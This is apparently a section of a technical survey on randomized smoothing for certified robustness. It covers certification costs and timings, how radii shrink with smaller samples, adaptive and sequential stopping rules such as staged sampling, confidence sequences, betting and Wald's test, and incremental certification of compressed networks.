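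### Timings from 2019 to 2026

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Predicting the class of an ImageNet image from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, so certification took about 730 times as long.

Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at 110 seconds each would take about 64 days for a single noise level. This helps explain why papers usually certify about 500 of them, which takes 15 hours. The full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images takes about 42 hours.

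Graphics cards have since become faster, but the networks have grown. Many recent systems use denoised smoothing, in which a diffusion model removes the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the image. This lets the user combine pretrained models, but every noisy copy has to go through both. For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues use a denoiser with 50 million parameters and a vision transformer with 87 million. Certifying an image with 10,000 samples takes 14.07 seconds on an RTX 4090, almost the same as in 2019 with ten times as many samples.

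Their ImageNet pipeline is much slower, with a 552-million-parameter denoiser and a 305-million-parameter classifier. We can estimate its speed from the time they took to label the training images with suitable noise levels, which was 42.2 hours on 128 cards. If this covered all 1.28 million images, with 100 noisy copies of each at each of two noise levels, each card ran about 13 passes per second. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 694 passes per second, close to the 711 implied by the certification time, so the method seems sound.

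| Model | Graphics card | Samples | Time per certificate | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer network, CIFAR-10 (2019) | RTX 2080 Ti | 100,000 | 15 s | 0.15 ms |
| 50-layer network, ImageNet (2019) | RTX 2080 Ti | 100,000 | 110 s | 1.1 ms |
| Denoiser and transformer, CIFAR-10 (2025) | RTX 4090 | 10,000 | 14 s | 1.4 ms |
| Denoiser and transformer, ImageNet (2025) | RTX 4090 | 10,000 | about 13 min (estimate) | about 76 ms |

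With 100,000 samples, the last pipeline would take about two hours per image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* also uses 10,000 samples for a denoised transformer on ImageNet, five times as many as it uses for the 50-layer network.

A language model needs one pass per noisy copy to classify a text, but if it writes an answer, it needs roughly one pass for every token, or word fragment, it produces. With 220 samples per input, as in the intrusion detection system described earlier, 50-token answers would take about 11,000 passes. Many large models are also available only through a paid interface. At a tenth of a cent per call, 100,000 samples would cost $100 for one input, and 100 samples would cost ten cents.

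### What parallel hardware changes

The noisy copies do not depend on one another, so a graphics card can process many at once, and a cluster can divide them among its cards. Batching reduces the time per pass until the card is fully busy, after which larger batches help little. Cohen and colleagues' 100-copy predictions took 1.5 milliseconds per pass, compared with 1.1 for full certificates, so 100 copies already kept the card fairly busy.

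Adding cards reduces the delay but not the total computation. A hundred cards could cut the time to certify an image from 110 seconds to about 1.1 seconds, but they would still use 110 card-seconds and about the same energy. With a constant stream of images, a hundred cards certify about 100 images every 110 seconds, whether they share the work on each image or each process a separate one.

The ImageNet training labels involved the same trade-off between number of cards and elapsed time. Producing them on one card would have taken 225 days instead of 42.2 hours, but the total is about 5,400 card-hours either way. Only fewer passes or a network that needs less compute per pass would reduce that total.

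### Predicting the loss of radius

The simplest way to save passes is to lower n for every input. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100x Sample Efficiency*, derive a formula for the radius this loses:

1. Replace the Clopper–Pearson bound with the normal approximation, so that the expected lower bound is p_A − t, where t = z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n).
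2. Replace Φ⁻¹ with an approximation that Haim Shore published in 1982, Φ⁻¹(p) ≈ 5.063(p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135).
3. Substitute p_A − t for p, and keep only the terms proportional to t.
4. Divide by the radius that unlimited sampling would give.

The result is

R_n/R_∞ ≈ 1 − 0.135(z/√n)h(p_A),

where h(p) = (p^(−0.365)(1 − p)^0.5 + p^0.5(1 − p)^(−0.365)) / (p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135).

The noise level σ cancels, so for a given p_A the relative loss is the same at every σ. Seferis and colleagues treat h as a constant, 12.14, for p_A above 0.8, which gives the rule 1 − 1.64z/√n from the discussion of the radius cap. If p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the coefficient is 2 instead of 1.64.

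Shore's approximation to Φ⁻¹(p) is accurate to about 0.02 for p up to 0.999. Closer to 1 it underestimates, giving 3.60 instead of 3.72 at 0.9999, and it cannot exceed 5.063, although Φ⁻¹ has no upper limit. The normal approximation is also least accurate near 1, so the formula is least reliable for the inputs with the largest radii.

Seferis and colleagues use the two-sided value of z, 3.29 at α = 0.001, but CERTIFY's bound is one-sided, so z should be 3.09. The higher value makes the predicted loss about 6 percent too large.

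A user who already has n votes can also solve the formula for the p_A that would produce the observed radius, then use that p_A to predict the radius for a larger sample. The prediction can help the user decide whether more passes are worthwhile, but it is not a certificate. It is also unreliable when the votes are unanimous, because a hundred unanimous votes are quite likely at both p_A = 0.99 and p_A = 0.9999, which support radii of 2.33σ and 3.72σ.

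### Testing the claim of 100-fold savings

Seferis and colleagues tested the rule on the networks that Cohen and colleagues released, using 500 images from each dataset and α = 0.001. The next table shows their average radii as shares of the average at the largest sample size they list.

| Dataset | σ | n = 25 | n = 100 | n = 250 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 23% | 51% | 65% | 81% |
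| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 23% | 53% | 67% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 24% | 55% | 71% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 22% | 55% | 72% | 87% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 20% | 44% | 56% | 70% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 20% | 44% | 56% | 82% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 22% | 49% | 61% | 76% |

According to the abstract, reducing the sample by "one or two orders of magnitude" commonly shrinks the radius by about 20 percent. On CIFAR-10, where the largest sample is 10,000, this is roughly right for a tenfold reduction, which shrinks the radius by 13 to 19 percent, but a hundredfold reduction shrinks it by 45 to 49 percent.

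The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because the paper's table gives the largest sample as 10,000, while its text compares 100,000 samples with 100. The results fit 100,000 better. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 samples raises the radius of an image with unanimous votes by 30 percent, from 2.46σ to 3.20σ, but the reported average radius rises by 43 percent at σ = 0.25. Only images with small radii can gain more than 30 percent, and they contribute little to the average.

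The 82 percent figure for ImageNet at σ = 0.5 also looks like an error. It implies that the average radius rises by 28 percent between 500 and 1,000 samples, but the rise is 9 to 11 percent in every other row of the paper's data.

If the ImageNet baseline is 100,000 samples, a hundredfold reduction to 1,000 causes a loss of 24 to 30 percent in the two consistent rows. The claim in the title is therefore reasonable for someone who starts from the usual 100,000 samples and accepts that loss, but it does not hold for someone who already uses 10,000.

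The rule predicts the CIFAR-10 results fairly well. Relative to 10,000 samples, it gives 88 percent of the radius at 1,000 samples and 49 percent at 100. At 25 samples it fails, predicting a negative average radius. On ImageNet it overestimates the radius at 1,000 samples, predicting 84 percent of the radius at 100,000. This is probably because many of these images have a p_A very close to 1, where the loss is greater than the rule predicts. This could also explain why the CIFAR-10 networks lose slightly more of their radius at low noise.

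At such small budgets, the samples used to choose the class also matter, since a separate selection sample of 100 would double the total for a 100-sample certificate. Seferis and colleagues' algorithm instead uses the same votes to choose the class and to certify it, which is safe if the user halves α.

### Which certificates survive a smaller sample

An average over all images doesn't show where the loss occurs. The next table shows the share of votes the top class needs for a certificate at each radius, with α = 0.001. The last column gives the true probability that supports each radius.

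| Radius | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | True p_A needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 84% | 73.7% | 70.6% | 69.6% | 69.1% |
| 1σ | 95% | 87.7% | 85.3% | 84.5% | 84.1% |
| 1.5σ | 100% | 95.7% | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| 2σ | impossible | 99.1% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| 3σ | impossible | impossible | 99.97% | 99.90% | 99.87% |

When the sample size n is reduced, images lose their certificates if their vote share lies between the entries for the two sample sizes in the same row. At a radius of σ, reducing n from 100,000 to 1,000 affects only images with vote shares between about 84.5 and 87.7 percent, so images with a 95 percent vote share keep their certificates. At 3σ, the same reduction removes every certificate.

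*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* applies its 2,000-pass budget to the CIFAR-10 network that Cohen and colleagues had certified with 100,000 samples, also at σ = 0.5. The table compares the certified accuracies.

| Radius | 100,000 samples | 1,950 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 63.7% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 40.7% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 29.6% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 0 (above the cap) |

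Up to a radius of 0.75, using a sample about 50 times smaller lowers certified accuracy by only 2 to 2.5 percentage points. Part of this difference may be chance, because the smaller budget was tested on 4,096 images and the larger one on all 10,000. Seferis and colleagues' bound on the loss, z/√n, is 7.5 points here. They too found that the bound overstated the measured loss.

At a radius of 1.5, the smaller budget loses every certificate, because 1,950 unanimous votes certify a radius of at most 1.35 at this noise level. The loss would be larger on ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues certified 29 percent of images at a radius of 1.5 with σ = 0.5. A budget of 1,950 samples would certify none of them at that radius.

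Even 10,000 samples can be too few for a strong classifier, because at σ = 0.5 they cap the certified radius at 1.60. Sun and colleagues report 34.8 percent certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 for the pretrained ImageNet pipeline, so about a third of the images are close to the cap. With 100,000 samples, the cap would be 1.91, and many of these images might get larger certified radii.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* is less favourable to small samples and concludes that randomized smoothing cannot reduce its sampling to an acceptable budget. This does not contradict the results above, because the paper's target is a certification step that needs only a single pass. Ten unanimous votes at α = 0.001 give a lower confidence bound of almost exactly 0.5, so the radius is practically zero.

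Testing more images with fewer passes each can reduce the largest likely error in measured certified accuracy at moderate radii. The 50 million passes that certify 500 ImageNet images at the usual settings would certify 25,000 images at 2,000 passes each. The 95 percent margin of error from the choice of images would fall from about 4.4 percentage points to 0.6. If the smaller sample per image lowered measured certified accuracy by about 2 points, as on CIFAR-10, the largest likely error would fall from about 4.4 points to 2.6. However, a typical error would be no smaller, and the estimate would nearly always understate the classifier's robustness.

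### Choosing a noise level with 100 samples

Some decisions need only a rough estimate of the radius. To train the model that chooses the noise level for each image, Sun and colleagues first estimate every training image's radius at each candidate σ. They use 100 samples per estimate instead of the 10,000 they use for certificates, which reduces the computation for this step by 99 percent with little effect on the final certified accuracy. With 10,000 samples, making these estimates for the ImageNet training set would have taken about 540,000 card-hours, or 62 years on one card.

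A wrong estimate here can lead to a poor choice of σ, but it cannot make a certificate false, because the final certificate uses new samples. The training method also gives less weight to choices that hardly matter, because it sets target probabilities in proportion to e^radius, using the estimated radii. If the radii at three noise levels are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level gets a target of 71 percent. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets only 36 percent, so ranking the wrong level first does little harm.

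## Stopping early: adaptive sample sizes

Most of the usual 100,000 samples are unnecessary if we only need to know whether an input can be certified at one preset radius r, because CERTIFY then only has to check that p_A is above the threshold Φ(r/σ). For r = σ/2, 84 of 100 votes for the top class are enough. An input whose top class gets half the votes is almost as quick to rule out.

A procedure that answers this question can make two kinds of error. It can certify an input whose p_A is below the threshold, which is allowed with failure probability at most α, or fail to certify an input whose p_A is above the threshold, which is allowed with probability at most β. The standard method fixes α and n, which leaves β implicit and usually far smaller than necessary. Voráček gives the example of a true vote share of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of observing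 a share below 0.4 is at most about two in a billion with 1,000 samples, and at most e⁻²⁰⁰⁰ with 100,000. An adaptive procedure instead fixes α and β, and n depends on the votes.

### Sampling in stages

Horváth and colleagues designed a staged version of CERTIFY, mainly to offset the cost of running several networks as one base classifier. In its usual form it has four stages:

1. Draw the selection sample and fix the guess ĉ, as in CERTIFY.
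2. Draw 100 fresh votes and compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound with a failure probability of α/4. If the bound reaches the threshold, certify r and stop.
3. Otherwise, compute an upper bound with a failure probability of β/3. If it is below the threshold, give up and abstain.
4. Otherwise, repeat steps 2 and 3 with 1,000 fresh votes, then 10,000, then 120,000. If the last lower bound also falls short, abstain.

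Dividing α by four keeps the total chance of a false certificate at or below α, while β is divided by three because only the first three stages can stop early without certifying. With r = σ and α and β both set to 0.001, the first stage certifies an input that gets at least 96 of the 100 votes and stops without certifying one that gets 70 or fewer. Only inputs with 71 to 95 votes go on to the second stage.

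The last stage's 120,000 votes compensate for the stricter α. When the votes are unanimous, s stages at α/s give the same maximum radius as n votes at α if the last stage has n(1 + ln s / ln(1/α)) votes. This is about 120,000 for n = 100,000 and s = 4. When the votes are more mixed, the gap between the vote share and the bound is still about 3 percent wider than CERTIFY's.

The next table shows where the procedure stopped on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and a network trained with Gaussian noise. The saving is relative to drawing 100,000 samples for every image.

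| Target radius | Stopped at 100 | At 1,000 | At 10,000 | At 120,000 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (σ) | 75.4% | 16.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 20-fold |
| 0.75 (3σ) | 48.8% | 11.6% | 29.4% | 10.2% | 6-fold |

At a target radius of σ, the 3 percent of images that reached the last stage used about 80 percent of all forward passes. At 3σ, the first two stages can only abstain, because certifying that radius at α/4 takes more than 6,000 votes even if they are unanimous, so every certifiable image must reach the third stage. With a stronger training method, the saving at σ rose to 34-fold.

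Voráček's description of the staged method as "only a heuristics" is too harsh. Horváth and colleagues chose the stage sizes by experiment, but they prove the limit on false certificates. They also prove that the procedure gives up before the last stage only with confidence 1 − β that the certificate is out of reach. This β guarantee does not cover abstentions at the last stage, where an input just above the threshold usually ends up. It also does not cover a wrong guess ĉ, which makes the procedure give up on a certifiable input, although with 100 selection votes this is rare except at very small radii.

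Splitting α evenly among four stages makes the requirements only slightly stricter. In the example with r = σ, the first requirement rises from 95 votes to 96. The wide spacing between stages is more wasteful, because an input that could be decided with 1,500 votes has to go through 11,100. The procedure also discards the votes from earlier stages, although the division of α would allow it to pool them.

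### A sample size for each input

The staged method needs a target radius. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, instead let the user choose how much radius to give up. Their method looks for the smallest sample whose radius is at most U below the one that a full sample of k votes would give:

1. For each possible vote share p, compute the radius from k votes. Then find the smallest sample size, ψ(p), whose radius at the same share is at most U smaller. This table depends on σ, α, k and U but not on the network, and takes less than a second to prepare.
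2. For each input, draw a pilot sample of k/100 votes, and compute a two-sided interval for p_A.
3. Look up ψ at both ends of the interval and take the larger value, k̂.
4. Draw votes until there are k̂ in total, and compute the lower bound and the radius from all of them.

Suppose k = 100,000, σ = 1, U = 0.05 and α = 0.001. The method needs about 7,000 votes if the pilot gives 900 of 1,000 votes to one class, but about 82,000 if the pilot is unanimous, because p_A may then be extremely close to 1, where the radius still grows noticeably with n.

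With these values of k, σ and U, the input-specific method used an average of 25,987 samples per ImageNet image and certified 500 images in 250 minutes instead of 962. The fairest comparison is with a uniform method that gives every image 26,000 samples, since it takes just as long. The input-specific method had an average certified radius of 0.958, against 0.917 for the uniform one, and no image's radius fell by more than 0.05, against 0.35. At a radius of 3.5, its certified accuracy was 13.4 percent, while the uniform method's was zero because 26,000 votes cap the radius at 3.46. At a radius of 0.5, the uniform method was slightly more accurate, at 37.2 percent against 36.8, because the input-specific method takes samples away from inputs with low p_A. Part of the gain in average radius therefore comes from the average's bias towards inputs that f already classifies reliably.

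The proven limit on the loss applies to the two radii computed as if the observed vote share equalled p_A exactly. The actual radii vary with the votes, so the limit describes a typical loss.

A more serious weakness is that the certificate reuses the pilot votes. They choose the class and determine k̂, then count again towards the final bound at the full α. The class and the sample size therefore both depend on the votes being counted, so the standard guarantee no longer applies, although the extra error is probably small. Drawing k̂ fresh votes after the pilot would restore the guarantee, but would take 1,000 extra forward passes per image, or about 4 percent of the average in the ImageNet test.

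### Intervals that hold at every sample size

Both methods let the program check the votes only at a few fixed points. A confidence sequence removes this restriction by giving an interval after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain the true p. The user can stop at any time and for any reason, even because the latest interval looks favourable. To test a target radius, the program certifies as soon as the lower end rises above the threshold and stops without certifying as soon as the upper end falls below it. If the probability that any lower end exceeds p is at most α, and the probability that any upper end falls below p is at most β, the program wrongly certifies with probability at most α and wrongly rejects the radius with probability at most β.

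An obvious construction computes an ordinary interval after each sample t and gives it a share α_t of the failure probability, with all the shares adding up to α. The shares have to shrink slightly faster than 1/t, since the sum of 1/t has no limit. The width of the interval is then of order

√((log(1/α) + log t)/t).

This is wider than necessary. According to the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from its mean over an unlimited series, the best possible width is of order

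√((log(1/α) + log log t)/t).

Voráček reaches this rate by updating the interval only when t is a power of 2. At t = 2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the program computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, in its randomized form, with failure probability

α_k = α/(k(k + 1)).

These shares add up to α, because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), and all the terms except the first cancel. Since k = log₂ t, the term log(1/α_k) is about log(1/α) + 2 log log₂ t, which gives the double logarithm. Between updates the last interval remains valid. It is based on more than half of the current votes, so it is at most about √2 times as wide as a new one would be.

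The table shows how much this flexibility loosens the lower bound at three of the update points, for α = 0.001 and votes that are not close to unanimous. Each entry is the gap between the vote share and the lower bound, divided by the gap for a single bound planned in advance. The last column uses α/(t(t + 1)) after each sample.

| Samples | Update at powers of 2 | Update after every sample |
|---|---|---|
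| 1,024 | 1.39 | 1.94 |
| 131,072 | 1.46 | 2.40 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.48 | 2.57 |

Doubling the sample between updates is simple to analyse but can waste almost half of the samples if an input would have passed just after an update. In his experiments, Voráček increased the sample by only 10 percent between updates and used shares of 5α/((k + 4)(k + 5)). This gives about 120 updates in the first 100,000 samples, so each interval is roughly 10 percent wider than with doubling, but the wait for the next check is always short. He found the results were not sensitive to these choices.

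Instead of drawing a pilot sample, as Chen and colleagues do, one can also sample until the interval from a confidence sequence is short enough. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, reaching a width of 0.02 took 49,198 samples on average with the union-bound sequence and 94,900 with the staged method's schedule. Reaching 0.01 took 197,628 with the union-bound sequence and 768,560 with the staged schedule. These widths are for p_A, however, and converting to a radius with Φ⁻¹ stretches them when p_A is near 1. If the votes are unanimous, the interval's upper end is 1, which corresponds to an infinite radius, so no finite sample can show that the certified radius is within 0.05 of the true one. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the radius with the one 100,000 votes would give.

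### Betting against a vote share

Voráček's other construction sets up a gambling game for each candidate value p. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each vote, bets a fraction q̂ of their current wealth on ĉ and the rest against it. A vote for ĉ multiplies the wealth by q̂/p, and any other vote multiplies it by (1 − q̂)/(1 − p).

If p is the true probability, the game is fair, because the expected multiplier is p × q̂/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q̂)/(1 − p) = 1 for every q̂. By Ville's inequality, the wealth in a fair game has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. This is because a gambler who stops on reaching 1/α cannot make a fair game profitable by stopping. The expected wealth is still at most 1, so the probability of holding 1/α is at most α.

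A program can therefore permanently drop a value p from the interval once the wealth in the game for p reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 for α = 0.001. It drops the true p with probability at most α, however long it samples.

The wealth grows fastest in the long run if q̂ equals the true vote share. Since the gambler doesn't know that share, Voráček uses

q̂ = (H + 1/2)/(t + 1),

where H is the number of votes for ĉ among the t votes so far. The raw share H/t would be 0 or 1 after the first vote, and the gambler would lose everything the first time the votes disagreed.

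With r = 0.5 and σ = 1, the candidate to rule out is p = 0.6915. Suppose the fourth vote goes to another class.

| Vote | q̂ before the vote | For ĉ? | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.75 | yes | 1.08 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.833 | yes | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.875 | no | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.7 | yes | 1.01 | 0.39 |

At first the gambler loses money while learning the vote share. If ĉ's share then settles at 90 percent, the wealth is about 2 after 20 votes, 18 after 40 and 580 after 70, and it passes 1,000 at around the 73rd vote. The program then certifies the radius. A single test planned for 50 votes would have succeeded with 45 votes for ĉ, but nobody could have known beforehand that 50 would be enough.

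The gambler's wealth grows much more slowly when the true share is close to the candidate. In Voráček's example, a coin lands heads 51 times in 100, and the gambler bets 51 percent on heads in a game fair for p = 0.5. Each head multiplies the wealth by 1.02 and each tail by 0.98, so 100 tosses multiply it by 1.02⁵¹ × 0.98⁴⁹, or about 1.02. The paper gives 1.04 because it divides by 1.02 for each tail instead of multiplying by 0.98. At the correct rate, the wealth takes about 34,500 tosses to reach 1,000, roughly twice as many as the paper's figure implies.

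Running a separate game for every p between 0 and 1 would be impossible, but the bets do not depend on p. The program needs only the running sum of the logarithms of the winning bets, log Q, and then

log W(p) = log Q − H log p − (t − H) log(1 − p).

This function is convex in p, so the values not ruled out form an interval, and a binary search finds each end. For a single target radius, the program can skip this search. It can precompute, for each t, how many votes for ĉ rule out the threshold, then compare the count with this list as the votes arrive. Preparing the list for up to N votes takes at most 2N short steps.

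The betting intervals have width of order √((log(1/α) + log t)/t), so the union-bound intervals are eventually narrower. At practical sample sizes, betting often does better because it can stop after any vote and does not divide α among separate tests.

### Wald's test and the cost of close inputs

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test shows how few samples any procedure could need on average. It compares two exact values, the threshold p and an alternative q. After each vote, it divides the probability of all the votes so far under q by their probability under p. Sampling stops when this ratio rises to about (1 − β)/α, which favours q, or falls to about β/(1 − α), which favours p. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with equal or lower error probabilities needs fewer observations on average, whichever of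 the two values is true.

In smoothing the true share q is unknown, so Voráček uses Wald's test, with q supplied, as an unattainable ideal. It is also the betting game with the best possible bets, because the gambler's wealth is exactly this ratio when q̂ = q. The logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

per vote, so the test takes about ln(1/α)/D votes. Having to estimate q reduces the gambler's log wealth by about ½ ln t + 0.2. The table uses both expressions for a target radius of 0.5 at σ = 1, with α and β at 0.001.

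| True p_A | True radius | Wald's test with q known | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | about 90 | about 120 |
| 0.692 | 0.502 | about 10 million | about 23 million |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | about 40,000 | about 74,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | about 830 | about 1,300 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 | about 55 | about 74 |

Close to the threshold, D is about (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so even the ideal test needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(q − p)², as the voting test does for close votes. The program would probably never stop on an input exactly at the threshold.

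If p_A varies smoothly across a set of images, with some on both sides of the threshold, the average number of samples per image is infinite in theory when n has no limit. Halving the distance to the threshold halves the number of images within that distance but quadruples the samples each one needs, so the closest images account for most of the total. Every practical program therefore needs a maximum sample size. With a maximum, the α guarantee still holds but the β guarantee does not, because the program has to abstain on any image still undecided at the maximum.

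The program can settle close inputs by giving up on them once the upper end of the interval falls below the threshold plus a margin η, instead of the threshold itself. Every input is then settled by the time its interval is narrower than η, and β still holds for all inputs with p_A at least η above the threshold. The margin has to be fairly large to save many samples, since Voráček's average for a width of 0.01 was nearly 200,000 samples.

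### Sample counts on CIFAR-10

Voráček compared the three procedures on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1 and α = 0.001, using a 40-layer network trained on noisy images. He then retrained the network and repeated the experiment. The table gives the average number of samples needed to decide whether an image is certifiable at each radius.

| Network | Procedure | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
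| First | Staged | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| First | Union bound | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| First | Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |
| Retrained | Staged | 4,150 | 2,266 | 4,760 |
| Retrained | Union bound | 2,665 | 1,674 | 3,717 |
| Retrained | Betting | 2,206 | 1,665 | 3,932 |

All three methods used far fewer than 100,000 samples, and both confidence sequences used fewer than the staged method in every column. The staged method needed 3.7 times as many samples as betting at radius 0.5 with the first network, but 1.2 times as many at radius 2 with the retrained one. Betting used fewer samples than the union bound in five of the six comparisons and more in the other, so neither sequence is clearly better.

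Retraining the network quadrupled the average number of samples the betting procedure used at radius 0.5, a larger change than any difference between the procedures in that column. This would be expected if a few images near the threshold account for most of the samples, because retraining changes which images are near it. An average from one network is therefore weak evidence of how many samples a procedure saves. Horváth and colleagues report the shares of images settled within 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples, which are more stable and more informative.

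Larger radii also increase the minimum number of votes needed. If every vote goes to ĉ, betting needs 25 votes to certify a radius of 0.5 and about 460 to certify a radius of 2, while a single planned test needs 19 and 301.

The savings in time were smaller than the savings in samples. For the first network, the betting procedure took 0.05 seconds per image at radius 0.5, compared with 0.13 for the staged one, and 0.17 compared with 0.30 at radius 2. Stages of 100 or 1,000 noisy copies fill a graphics card's batches, but a rule that may stop after any vote can leave part of a batch unused. Voráček filled each batch of 100 with copies of several undecided images, choosing those with the fewest samples so far. A service that receives one image at a time cannot do this, so it saves less time by stopping at vote 73 instead of vote 100.

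### When to keep a fixed sample

Early stopping requires a question that can be answered with a finite number of votes. A user who wants the largest possible radius for each image has no natural stopping point, because the cap on the certified radius keeps rising with n. If the sample size is fixed anyway, a confidence sequence only loosens the bound, because it allows for interim looks at the data that the user never takes.

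This also applies to soft scores, for which betting bounds are otherwise attractive. Liang, for example, applies a betting sequence to scores at fixed sample sizes. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, explain why this is inefficient. A gambler with ordinary bets can reach the required wealth and then lose it, or finish with too little to rule anything out. Their method recalculates each bet from the number of rounds left and the factor by which the wealth still has to grow. It stops betting once it reaches the target and bets aggressively when few rounds remain. Applied to Hoeffding's inequality, this rule gives an interval that is never wider than the original and sometimes narrower. It is unnecessary for hard votes at a fixed n, because the randomized Clopper–Pearson bound is already optimal.

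Sequential stopping has been adopted more visibly outside randomized smoothing than within it. In 2026, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* still describes 10,000 to 100,000 samples per input as typical. *RRISE* mentions confidence sequences as a way to reduce average computation, but objects that they still require noisy forward passes for each new input.

The most similar recent work is *ProCerDCL* (2026), which checks whether a compiler has changed a neural network's behaviour while optimising it. It runs the network repeatedly and stops once the failure rate is provably either at most θ or above θ + η. To decide when to stop, it uses either a confidence sequence or Clopper–Pearson intervals corrected for a planned set of checkpoints. If it reaches a maximum number of runs without establishing either bound, it returns no verdict.

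Early stopping is also useful for language models, because each sampled answer takes many forward passes. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) draws answers to the same question until one of them provably has more than a required share of the model's probability. Each distinct answer has its own wealth process, so no evidence is lost when a different answer takes the lead. The probability of ever certifying an answer below the required share is at most α over all answers and all stopping times. A smoothed classifier could use the same design to avoid drawing a selection sample. As in smoothing, certification does not ensure that the answer is correct, and a confidently wrong model gets its wrong answer certified quickly.

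*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops sampling once it can tell whether the rate of unacceptable answers is above a limit. Its interval extends

√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n))

on either side of the observed rate, where δ is the permitted error. The paper states that this holds for all n at once, but the correction is too small. At n = 2ᵏ the formula allows an error of δ/(k + 1), and these shares add up to more than any limit as k grows. For a true rate of one half, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the interval will eventually miss the true value with certainty, although this could take an extremely long time. Voráček's k(k + 1) avoids the problem, because its shares shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

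## Reusing samples when the model changes, and cheaper ensembles

Developers often compress a network before deploying it, for example by quantizing its weights (storing them at lower numerical precision) or pruning it (removing the smallest weights). The compressed network needs new certificates. Tools that search for a good compression produce many candidates, and certifying each one from scratch can take hours even for 500 images.

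A compressed network usually returns the same class as the original on almost every noisy copy of an input. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) uses this agreement to carry a certificate over to the compressed network with relatively few forward passes.

### Counting disagreements

During the first certification, the program stores the guess ĉ, the lower confidence bound L, the random seed of each noisy copy and the class that f returned on it. To certify the changed network f′, it then takes four steps:

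1. Recreate some of the stored noisy copies from their seeds, and run f′ on each.
2. Count the copies on which f′ and f return different classes.
3. From this count, compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound ζ on the probability of disagreement, with failure probability α_ζ.
4. If L − ζ is above 1/2, return ĉ and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L − ζ). Otherwise abstain.

Whenever f returns ĉ, f′ either returns ĉ too or disagrees with f. The probability that f′ returns ĉ is therefore at least p_A minus the probability of disagreement, and so at least L − ζ if both bounds hold. The result can be false only if L is too high or ζ is too low, which happens with probability at most α + α_ζ. Adding the two failure probabilities does not require independence, so both bounds can use the same noise. New noise would require running both networks on every copy, doubling the work.

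If a user carries one certificate over to k networks, the chance that any of the new certificates is false is at most α + kα_ζ, because they all share the same L. As with any reused noise, this assumes that nobody used the noise to choose the new networks. Ugare and colleagues expect developers to distribute the seeds with certified networks, so a compression tool could favour, even by accident, a network that agrees with the original more often on the noisy copies generated from those seeds than on others. Checking the final choice on new noise avoids this problem.

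### Why a small sample is enough

A probability near 0 or 1 takes far fewer samples to bound tightly than one near 1/2. Ugare and colleagues calculate that, for a target error of 0.5 percentage points at α = 0.01, a probability of 0.5 takes 216,900 samples and one of 0.05 takes 41,500. Mild compression of the model usually changes the predicted class on well under 5 percent of noisy copies.

Suppose 100,000 votes gave L = 0.95, which certifies a radius of 1.64σ, and the compressed network disagrees with the original on 3 of 1,000 stored copies. With α_ζ = 0.001, ζ is 0.013, so the compressed network's bound is 0.937 and its radius is 1.53σ. Certifying it from scratch with 1,000 copies would typically give about 952 votes for ĉ and, at the same total failure probability of 0.002, a bound of 0.929 and a radius of 1.47σ. Matching the 0.937 bound from scratch would take about 2,100 copies.

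| Disagreements in 1,000 | ζ | L − ζ | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.943 | 1.58σ |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.937 | 1.53σ |
| 8 | 0.021 | 0.929 | 1.47σ |
| 30 | 0.051 | 0.899 | 1.28σ |

In this example, the incremental method loses its advantage at about eight disagreements. The method is also stricter than necessary, because it counts copies on which f′ returns ĉ and f does not. Only copies on which f returns ĉ and f′ returns something else can lower the probability of ĉ. Counting only these would give a smaller ζ with essentially the same proof.

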